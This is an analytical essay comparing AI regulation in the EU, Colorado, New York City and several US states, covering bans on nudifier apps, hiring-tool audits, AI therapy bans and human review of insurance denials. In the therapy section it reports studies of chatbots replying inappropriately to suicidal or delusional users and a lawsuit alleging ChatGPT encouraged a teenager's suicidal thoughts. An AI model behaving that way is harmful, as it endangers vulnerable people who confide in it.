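A country's police can use the exemptions to the ban only if national law allows it, so where a parliament does nothing, the ban is complete. The police also need a judge's approval, a requirement that two New Orleans council members tried and failed to add to their city's 2022 rules. A bigger gap than the exemptions is that the ban covers only real-time scanning, not searches of recorded footage after a crime, which San Francisco forbids.

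### Two new bans on sexual images

The newest bans come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify the AI Act that also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It added two entries to Article 5 that have applied since 2 December 2026. One bans AI that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other bans AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Neither was in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. The member states and the European Parliament each added a version in early 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

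The main target is "nudifier" apps, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a nude. But general image generators can do the same. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, regulators in the EU and Britain had opened investigations into sexualised images such as those from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, explain the limits of the ban on intimate images. The ban does not cover cartoons, images of people who do not exist, virtual clothes-fitting that exposes nothing intimate, or edits that do not make an existing image more explicit. Police may generate child abuse material to investigate crimes where national law allows it, and testers may try to make a system produce it to check its safeguards.

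A company that supplies an AI system breaks either ban if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. It also does so if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A business that only uses a system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the material, so an advertising agency that makes product photos with an image generator that lacks adequate safeguards does not break either ban.

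The intended-purpose rule works like the purpose test in American polygraph law, and on its own it would have the same weakness. The maker of a nudifier could avoid the ban by calling the app a photo editor and deleting the incriminating adverts. The safeguards rule closes this loophole, because an app that makes nude images of people on request does so foreseeably, whatever its maker calls it.

### From a banned output to a standard of care

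Lawmakers could not ban every system able to produce these images, since that would include most image generators, and they could not demand perfect prevention. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the ban but warned that nobody can guarantee that users won't get round a safeguard. They wanted companies to be liable only for failing to take adequate precautions, and anyone who removes those precautions from an open model to be responsible for the result. The final law largely follows this approach. For general tools, it therefore works less like a ban on a use than like negligence law, which holds people liable for failing to take enough care.

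The recitals list possible precautions, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. Precautions are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk in the particular case.

The law does not specify how much reduction is sufficient. Suppose users ask an image generator for nudes of real people a million times a month, and its filters stop 99.9% of these requests. That still leaves 1,000 images a month, perhaps more than a small nudifier makes. The nudifier is illegal whatever its output, while the generator is probably legal if no competitor does better. The generator might become illegal a year later without changing, if a competitor's filter improves.

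It is harder to tell how the ban applies to open models, which anyone can download and alter. If a user can switch off the filter by deleting one line of code, it is unclear whether that is a "significant technical modification", for which the developer is not responsible, or a foreseeable misuse that the developer should have prevented. Ireland supported the ban during the negotiations but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences (Council of the EU, 2026).

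A ban probably has to be somewhat vague to cover general tools. A fixed list of safeguards would soon be out of date, and a fixed failure rate would be hard to measure and would let developers know exactly how much abuse they could tolerate. But firms face fines of up to 7% of turnover under a standard that the Commission has not finished explaining. It published draft guidelines on the new bans on the day the bans took effect, and it is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

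### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have fined anyone under Article 5, 22 months after the first bans took effect. National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. The Office's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It has no authority over AI that the police use, AKOS explains, so national authorities must enforce the limits on live facial recognition.

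Many of these authorities started late. The EU acknowledged in the recitals of the amending law that countries were slow to set up supervision of the Act. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, opened its national AI office only about five months before the nudifier ban began.

People can now complain to these authorities or go to court themselves, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the first day of the new bans, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudifiers off their app stores, search results and social networks. It used the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act.

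NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online on the afternoon the ban took effect. Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned the check from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green who has been a target of deepfakes, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too soon to judge a ban, although the sites had more than four months' notice.

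Only one site, under Estonian law, seemed to have gone. This is consistent with the ban working mainly on firms within the EU's reach, though one site is weak evidence. The sites had more than 38 million visits in October, just over 6 million of them from the EU. A foreign operator that ignored the ban would risk about a sixth of its traffic if the EU managed to block it. A small firm would also face a lower cap on fines.

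For this reason some critics want the EU to go after the companies that nudifiers depend on. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), from the same think tank, describes a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The search linked 50 of them, including one in six of the women, to sexual deepfakes. That count relies partly on search results for pages that may never have held an image, and the researchers found live manipulated images of only eight members, all women. But 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudifier next to a politician's portrait or biography. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover those pages and the misuse of open models. They also want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to have a duty to check whom they serve, since a nudifier abroad still needs someone to process its customers'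 payments.

Businesses and other groups that answered the Commission's consultation on the original list instead mostly wanted clearer definitions, especially of emotion recognition, biometric sorting and social scoring (European Commission, 2025). The Commission noted that the replies may not represent the people whom AI affects most. Narrower definitions would give firms more certainty but would also make it easier to design a product that falls just outside them.

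## Risk tiers in the EU, Colorado and New York City

Software that ranks job applicants is legal in the EU, Colorado and New York City, but lawmakers in each place have attached duties to it. The EU has postponed its duties by 16 months. Colorado repealed its first set before they took effect and passed lighter ones. New York City's have been in force since July 2023, but very few employers have shown any sign of following them. The EU's bans started on time, though this may not mean that bans hold up better than risk tiers.

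### A CV screener in the EU's high-risk tier

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety check, as some medical devices do, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III. The annex lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure such as power and water, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections. Essential services include credit scoring, welfare benefits and the pricing of life and health insurance. The employment uses include software that filters applications, evaluates candidates, helps decide promotions and dismissals, or monitors staff.

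If a supermarket chain uses a software company's program to rank 200 applicants by their CVs and choose 20 to interview, the Act calls the company the provider and the chain the deployer. The provider has most of the duties. It must manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and test for accuracy and security. It must also design the program to keep logs and to let a person understand and override its output.

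The supermarket chain must follow the company's instructions, put a trained person in charge of oversight and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses the program, and a rejected applicant can ask how the program was used in the decision. The fine for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, less than half the maximum for a banned use.

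According to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), outside assessors have a role within Annex III only for biometric systems. The company therefore checks the CV screener's compliance itself, and no outside review is required before it goes on sale. Authorities can ask for the paperwork later.

Self-assessment is much harder without technical standards, which turn a general duty into a test procedure. The Act requires the company to check whether the program shortlists, for example, 12% of the men and 9% of the women, but does not define how large a gap is too large. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies. Without them, it has to choose its own threshold, which a regulator may reject.

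### The exit for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system from the high-risk tier, even if its use is on the list, when it poses no significant risk of harm and does not materially influence decisions. The system must also do a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they will do a job.

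| What the program does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants by how well they fit the job | Yes, because this is profiling |
| Copies degrees, employers and dates into a spreadsheet | Probably not, because the task is narrow |
| Tidies the wording of a recruiter's finished notes | Probably not, because the human work is done |
| Tells a manager that one recruiter's rejections have become unusual | Probably not, if a person reviews the finding |
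| Writes a three-sentence summary of each CV | Unclear |

The summary is hard to classify. The company can call it preparatory, since a recruiter still makes the choice. But a recruiter with 200 applications may read only the summaries, and an applicant can lose an interview because the model mentions a career break and omits the reason for it, even if it produces no score. If the summary calls an applicant "a strong candidate", the program has evaluated them, and the company would struggle to deny that this is profiling.

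The company makes this judgment first. It must write down its reasons before the sale, show them to the authorities on request and enter the system in an EU database. The European Commission wanted to drop the registration duty for systems that use the exit, but the European Parliament and the member states kept it and only simplified the form (Cooley, 2026). That was the right decision, because regulators will be able to see in the database which companies have claimed the exit. Companies that decide their product isn't on the Annex III list at all won't appear there. It is too early to know how many companies will take either route.

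### Why the EU duties slipped

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force six days earlier, on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. AI that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

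The main official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. Governments were also late in setting up the authorities and the system of assessors, and the European Union recitals add that starting on time risked significantly higher costs. These are good reasons not to punish a company for missing a target that nobody had defined. But the delay began with public authorities and standards bodies, and job applicants will bear part of the burden.

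The Commission had proposed that companies' duties start six or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. The Parliament and the member states rejected this and set fixed dates, Cuatrecasas reports. Fixed dates are easier to plan for and prevent an open-ended delay. But if the standards are late again, companies will be able to make the same argument for postponement in the autumn of 2027.

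The delay also gives companies longer to sell systems that will escape the duties. A company that has lawfully sold one copy of a model before the start date can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. The maker of the CV screener could sell its first copy on 1 December 2027 and another thousand the next year. A significant design change ends this exemption, so the company has a reason to put off fixing a biased ranking. The exemption may not last, though, because software rarely stays unchanged for long, especially if it relies on another firm's general-purpose model. The bans on sexual images that lawmakers added in the same law have no such exemption for systems already on the market.

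Lawmakers narrowed the tier as well as delaying it. They moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act, and the Commission is to add equivalent duties to the machinery rules. Those duties should apply by August 2028. Lawmakers also redefined "safety component" to exclude AI that only assists users or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger people.

### Colorado replaces its high-risk law

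Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, resembled the EU's high-risk tier. Companies that used high-risk AI for decisions about jobs, loans or housing had to take steps to prevent discrimination, run risk-management programmes and write impact assessments. Lawmakers had been trying to revise the law since the governor signed it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). They had already postponed its start to 30 June 2026. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, challenged the law. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

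Businesses had complained that the risk-management and assessment duties were too broad, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump had also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the order criticised Colorado's. The lawsuit and the order probably affected the timing more than the outcome, since legislators had spent two years looking for a way out of the original duties.

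The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the Colorado AI Act. It applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that xAI's suit could still delay the start.

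If the supermarket chain used its CV screener in Denver, it would have to tell applicants about the program in advance, though a prominent link on its careers page would be enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it would have to explain in plain language what part the program played and how to get more information, including the program's name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used. The applicant could correct a wrong date on file but not the score. They could also ask for a person to reconsider the decision. That person would need the power to overturn it, and would have to look at primary evidence such as the CV and not simply defer to the program.

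The employer must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a review takes ten minutes and all 180 rejected applicants ask for one, the chain needs 30 hours. Reading all 200 CVs at the start would have taken about 33 hours, so the program would save almost no time, and the chain could plausibly call the reviews commercially unreasonable. It would have a weaker case for refusing if only 5% asked, because nine reviews take an hour and a half.

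The most important requirement dropped from the old law is the impact assessment. An applicant who asks for a review may get her own rejection reversed, but the chain no longer has to find out whether the program rejects women more often than men. Rejected applicants cannot find this out themselves, because each sees only one decision.

Discrimination law still applies, and SB 26-189 allows courts to divide the blame between the employer and the program's developer. It also voids contract clauses that make one side pay for the other's discrimination. Voiding these clauses may do more than the notices to make developers test their products, because developers can no longer rely on customers to cover their liability. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately.

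Enforcement looks limited. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post, or about two days a week. The money covers enforcement in seven areas of the economy and writing the rules, which are due by 1 January. Hospitals and insurers have wide exemptions, but not for their own hiring.

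A general-purpose chatbot falls outside the law if nobody sells or intends it for these decisions and its terms of use forbid them. A recruiter who pastes 200 CVs into one and asks for the best 20 intends it for such a decision, so the employer is probably covered. The chatbot's developer probably isn't, so it would not have to supply the documentation that a vendor of CV screeners must give its customers.

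### Do bans outlast tiers?

Emotion recognition offers the fairest comparison, because the EU bans it at work and treats it as high-risk in places such as shops. The ban took effect on schedule in February 2025, and the high-risk duties will start in December 2027, 34 months later. Lawmakers had planned an 18-month gap, and a delay to the high-risk duties added the other 16 months.

One reason is that a ban needs less preparation. An employer can stop scoring its staff's moods without a standard, an assessor or a database. The bans on sexual images are a partial exception, since makers of general tools are expected to keep their safeguards up to the state of the art. Even so, these bans apply from 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the amending law came into force.

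Another reason, which has little to do with the legal form, is that most companies never wanted to do what the EU banned, so they comply by doing nothing and have no reason to lobby. But many employers, banks and schools use software that the high-risk tier covers. Bans can also be weakened or reversed when they affect something a powerful group wants. EU governments secured exemptions for live facial recognition by their police, and Virginia and New Orleans dropped their facial recognition bans within two years.

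The EU's bans haven't been tested much either, because without any known fines, firms have had little reason to attack them. A ban or a tier that costs companies almost nothing is easy to keep. The American polygraph ban is better evidence that bans can last, because it ended a large business and has survived for 38 years. But employers had a legal replacement for the polygraph, which must have made the ban easier to accept.

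### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which has taken effect, covers software that helps decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must pay an independent auditor to check it every year for differences by race and sex, post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The city may fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no limit on bias, so an employer can publish an audit that found large differences and keep using the tool.

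The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's rules define this phrase narrowly. An employer is covered if it relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached by other means.

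| Weight of CV score | Weight of written test | Weight of interview | Covered by Local Law 144? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| One third | One third | One third | No |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | No |

An employer can therefore move outside the law by giving the interview a little more weight. An employer whose program screens people out before anyone reads their CVs seems to be relying on the program alone, but can say that recruiters are free to open any application. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that two employers with identical software can have different duties because they describe their hiring processes differently. Industry lobbying helped shape the definition.

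Colorado's test is harder to avoid than New York City's. It covers any output that affects the decision and is more than a minor factor, so a one-third weight would count. To fall outside it, an employer would need a program that organises or summarises applications without scoring or ranking them. The EU's exemption also depends on what the program does, whereas a New York employer can avoid the city's rule by keeping the same program and ranking and changing only the stated weight.

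### How many employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acting as job seekers searched for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Some of the other employers may not have used a covered tool, or may have been waiting for an auditor. Others may have decided that their tool was not covered, withheld an unflattering audit or posted it somewhere hard to find. The term "null compliance" describes this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no visible audit or notice is breaking the law.

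Employers had a financial reason not to publish audits. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published audit with a low ratio could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. This may also explain why 96% of the published ratios in the students' sample were above 0.8. An employer with a bad result was free to decide that its tool was not covered by the law, although nobody has shown how many did.

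For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, according to an industry report. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of this software only stores and sorts applications and would not be covered under any reading of the law. Even so, more than 2% of these companies probably use software that the law covers.

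The audits themselves were weak evidence. More than half contained at least one ratio below 0.8, and 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Missing data can change the result completely. If *x* applicants did not state their sex, the women's true selection rate lies between

*women selected / (women known + x)* and *(women selected + x) / (women known + x)*

If the earlier example also included 50 applicants of unknown sex, and all were women whom the program rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If all were women whom it selected, the rate would be 60% and the ratio 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that gave the number of applicants with unknown demographics, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that these applicants probably don't all belong to one group.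 If they instead resembled the applicants whose demographics were known, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applications, and in some cases auditors gave invented applicants random scores. Random scores don't systematically favour any group, so such an audit doesn't test the tool. Auditors could also pool data from many employers, so a company could post an audit that contained none of its own hiring decisions. Audits of HireVue tools that JetBlue, Pfizer, Burlington and Citizens posted seemed to share some underlying results.

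The measure for scoring tools also suits hiring poorly. Auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer with 200 applicants and 20 interview places is looking for the top tenth. Half the women and half the men could score above the median while nearly all the top 20 were men, and the audit would still show a perfect ratio of 1.

### What the state's auditors found

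In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relies mostly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its helpline about hiring tools never reached the agency in charge, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

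The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Even the auditors' count can't be used to estimate how many New York employers break the law. As Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 came from lists of companies that had already published an audit. The sample therefore left out employers that had published nothing, which were the most likely to be breaking the law.

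The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better training, clearer instructions for complaints and closer reviews of the audits it sees. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement and larger fines as a result. This seems optimistic, because the department refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process to look for unreported violations. Applicants who see no notice have no way of knowing there is anything to complain about.

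## US state bans on AI therapy and AI-only health insurance denials

Colorado lets employers use software to rank job applicants if they follow the required steps, but Illinois bars therapists from using software to counsel patients. Since 2025 several US states have banned AI from providing therapy, and others have forbidden health insurers to deny care based only on a program's output. People can still get something close to the banned therapy from general-purpose chatbots that aren't sold for that purpose. Insurers can keep using their software as long as a person makes the final decision, even if that person reviews the case only briefly.

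### What Illinois forbids

Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from providing or advertising therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly covers therapy by "Internet-based artificial intelligence". The Act defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. It also limits how licensed therapists may use AI.

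| Task | May a licensed therapist use AI for it? |
|---|---|
| Scheduling and billing | Yes |
| Writing notes from a recorded session | Yes, with the patient's written consent |
| Drafting a treatment plan | Yes, if the therapist reviews and approves it |
| Reassuring a distressed patient by message | No |
| Making a therapeutic decision independently | No |
| Detecting a patient's emotions or mental state | No |

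A therapist cannot get consent through general terms of use. After a hearing, the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can fine a violator up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm done.

The ban on detecting emotions is the oddest of these rules because it applies even with the patient's consent and the therapist's review. The EU bans emotion recognition at work but makes an exception for medical reasons, so a certified device that reads a patient's mood could be legal in a Paris clinic but illegal in a Chicago one. When California considered a similar rule, its Medical Board called the wording unclear and possibly unnecessary.

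Another drafting gap is that the Act's list of licensed professionals excludes physicians, so its limits on therapists' use of AI do not seem to bind psychiatrists. Read literally, the exclusion would also stop psychiatrists from offering therapy, which legislators cannot have intended.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". Software cannot qualify as peer support, which must come from people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction. But a company can present its chatbot as self-help, and whether the chatbot is exempt then depends largely on what the company claims about it.

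### Nevada, Utah and the later laws

Nevada's ban took effect a month before Illinois's. The Nevada Legislature's *AB406* bars companies from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Companies also may not claim their AI is a therapist or doctor. Public schools may not use AI as a counsellor, psychologist or social worker, though AI can still schedule appointments and manage records, according to Gigafact's *Does Nevada ban AI therapists?* (2025). The maximum fine is $15,000 per violation.

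Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates how companies run them. A company must tell users that the chatbot is not human before they first use it, when they return after seven days away, and whenever they ask. It may not sell what users type or use it to target adverts. A company that files a safety policy gains a defence if the state takes action against it. Fines reach $2,500 per violation, according to Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey of the statutes on an app company's website.

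Utah's rules protect users' privacy but don't require companies to show that their chatbots help anyone. Nevada's ban applies regardless of how well a chatbot works, so one that outperformed most therapists would still be illegal there. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, objects that the state may be denying residents a safe and effective treatment.

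| State | In force from | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Permits mental health chatbots, with disclosure and data duties |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Bans AI programmed to provide mental health care |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Bans therapy that no licensed professional conducts |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Follows Illinois closely |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Bans advertising AI as a mental health professional |
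| Vermont | Passed June 2026 | Bans therapy that no licensed professional provides |

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) leaves out Utah and adds Colorado and Maine. Its list includes Tennessee, whose law is much narrower than the others because it restricts only what a company says about its product. A Tennessee company could keep offering the same chatbot after July 2026 if it changed the description.

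California's legislature passed SB 903, a bill modelled on the Illinois law, by 74 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The bill would have barred anyone from offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots, which are designed for personal conversation. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a broad bill on children's chatbots, writing that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on their use by minors.

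There is little evidence yet of the Illinois ban's effects. While SB 903 was going through the California legislature, the state's Medical Board asked for any reports on the ban's effects and doubted that enough time had passed to judge them, according to CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026). The Illinois regulator can investigate a suspected violation without a complaint, but it is unclear whether it has fined anyone.

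### Confiding in chatbots that nobody sold as therapists

Some companies did respond. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the therapy app Ash had shut out users in Illinois and urged them to write to their legislators, complaining that the law left "unregulated chatbots" free to cause harm. Another app, Earkick, stopped calling its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" and began calling it a "chatbot for self care". Publishers of honesty tests made the same kind of change when they told employers to call a test a "questionnaire".

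Ash had a commercial interest in its complaint, but it was largely right about general-purpose chatbots. A model such as the one behind ChatGPT answers questions about code, recipes and divorce, so Nevada would struggle to show that its maker "specifically programmed" it to provide therapy. In Illinois, the maker could say that it provides no service for treating mental health. A user can still describe a panic attack and get much the same advice a therapy app would give.

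Chatbot characters are a harder case. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes one called "Psychologist", which claims expertise in "empathy" and "active listening" and answers anxious messages with reassurance. Unlike a plain chatbot, it is presented as a psychologist, so Nevada's rule against posing as a therapist might well apply. Renaming it "Good Listener" would weaken the state's case, even if its replies stayed the same.

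Many people already use general AI tools for mental health advice. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*, surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in early 2025. About 13% had used generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, rising to 22% among those aged 18 to 21. Two-thirds of the users sought such advice at least monthly, and 93% found it helpful, but this measures satisfaction, which might also be high for a chatbot that simply agreed with people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

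A ban on therapy products therefore moves more people to other software than it stops from using software. Suppose 1,000 people lose their therapy app, and 700 of them turn to a general chatbot, 100 find a human therapist and 200 get no help. Suppose too that a therapist is worth 6 points of benefit to a person, a general chatbot 2 and no help nothing. The group gets 2,000 points after the ban, so the ban does good only if the app was worth less than 2 points a person. If instead nobody finds a therapist and 300 get no help, the threshold falls to 1.4. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the case for the ban depends on how the app compares with a general chatbot and how many people can get human care.

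If lawmakers also banned general chatbots from emotional conversations, the chatbots would still have to recognise distress in order to refuse to discuss it, and turning away someone who mentions suicide could be worse than giving a clumsy answer. Teladoc Health, a telemedicine company, saw a related conflict between SB 903 and an earlier California law, SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Teladoc argued that this would require detecting mental states, which SB 903 restricted. The final version of SB 903 allowed such detection if a licensed professional reviewed and approved it, but a person in crisis cannot wait for that review.

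States have more often required safeguards, as the EU does for image generators that could make sexual images of real people. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which commonly cover disclosure, crisis protocols and protection for minors. Nine of the twelve take effect only in 2027. Because these laws concern how a chatbot behaves in a conversation, companies are less able to avoid them by relabelling the product, though they can still dispute whether it counts as a companion.

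### Do therapy chatbots work?

The best-known trial supporting therapy chatbots is Heinz, Mackin and colleagues' *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). The team at Dartmouth College built a chatbot called Therabot and trained it on expert-written dialogues. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to use it for four weeks or join a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among the depressed participants who used it, and anxiety symptoms by 31% among the anxious ones. The waiting group improved much less.

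These are large effects, but a waiting list is easy to outperform, because people on it know they are getting nothing, while people with a new chatbot expect to improve. The trial also did not compare Therabot with a general chatbot, which is the comparison a ban depends on. Clinicians and researchers monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, so the results are weaker evidence about an app that runs without supervision.

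In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave general models and commercial therapy bots messages that suggested delusions, suicidal thoughts and other conditions. The general models replied inappropriately about a fifth of the time, compared with 7% for human therapists. When a factual question hinted at suicide, some bots simply answered it. The models tested are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better. The test messages were also chosen to be difficult, so the rates do not apply to ordinary conversations.

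Most of the harms that have reached court involve general chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility. A law like Nevada's would probably not have applied, because ChatGPT was not a therapy product.

Supporters of the bans argue that therapists have training, duties of confidentiality and a licence to lose. Joy Alafia, head of the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, said in a statement from Senator Padilla's office that AI can "fail to recognize emotional cues" or "exacerbate psychotic episodes". Her members compete with chatbots for clients, but the argument about accountability still holds, because a patient can report a therapist to a board that can revoke their licence, and chatbots have no licence.

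Requiring a licence does not help people who cannot find a therapist. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to the same office, and none of the bans described here includes training or funding for more. The case for a ban is therefore strongest where human care is available and software might displace it, such as in a clinic that might replace its counsellors. The Illinois limits on licensed therapists address this risk and apply to people whom a regulator can find. They probably do more good than the limits on apps.

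A ban can also stop anyone from learning whether the products improve. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would exempt AI therapy within qualified research programmes. An earlier version of California's SB 903 let patients use products that the federal drug regulator had approved, but legislators removed that exemption, which annoyed the telehealth lobby group ATA Action. Both exemptions would make a ban easier to defend, because it would then apply mainly to untested products.

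### A person must decide the denial

Health insurers often check whether treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it, and many use software to do so. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars this software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions, after considering the patient's history and the requesting doctor's recommendation. The software must not rely solely on data about groups of other patients, and state regulators may inspect it.

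This is a partial ban, because the software may still sort requests, suggest a decision and approve care without human help. Restricting only denials is sensible, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can harm the patient's health. The ban also makes denials more expensive than approvals. If a reviewing doctor costs $150 an hour and spends ten minutes on a case, each denial costs $25 to make, so an insurer would lose money by refusing a $20 blood test. If the doctor spends one second, each denial costs about four cents and the ban has almost no effect.

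Other states passed similar laws in 2025. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial personally and use independent judgment. Texas bars reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly", which seems stricter than California's rule. But it is unclear whether the Texas ban applies when a program recommends a denial and a doctor accepts it.

California has since extended the idea to employment. Newsom signed SB 947 on the day he vetoed the therapy bill. It bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed its definitions as too broad. The word "solely" is more likely to make the law too narrow, since an employer might comply by having a manager glance at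 the software's decision. Colorado's new law instead gives rejected applicants a human review after the decision, but only if they ask for one.

### Do the reviewers review?

The clearest evidence that a human decision can be a formality predates these laws. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica investigation, described a system that compared diagnoses with a list of accepted tests and passed mismatches to Cigna's doctors. Over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes a claim, the work would have taken 50,000 hours, or roughly 150 doctors working full time for those two months.

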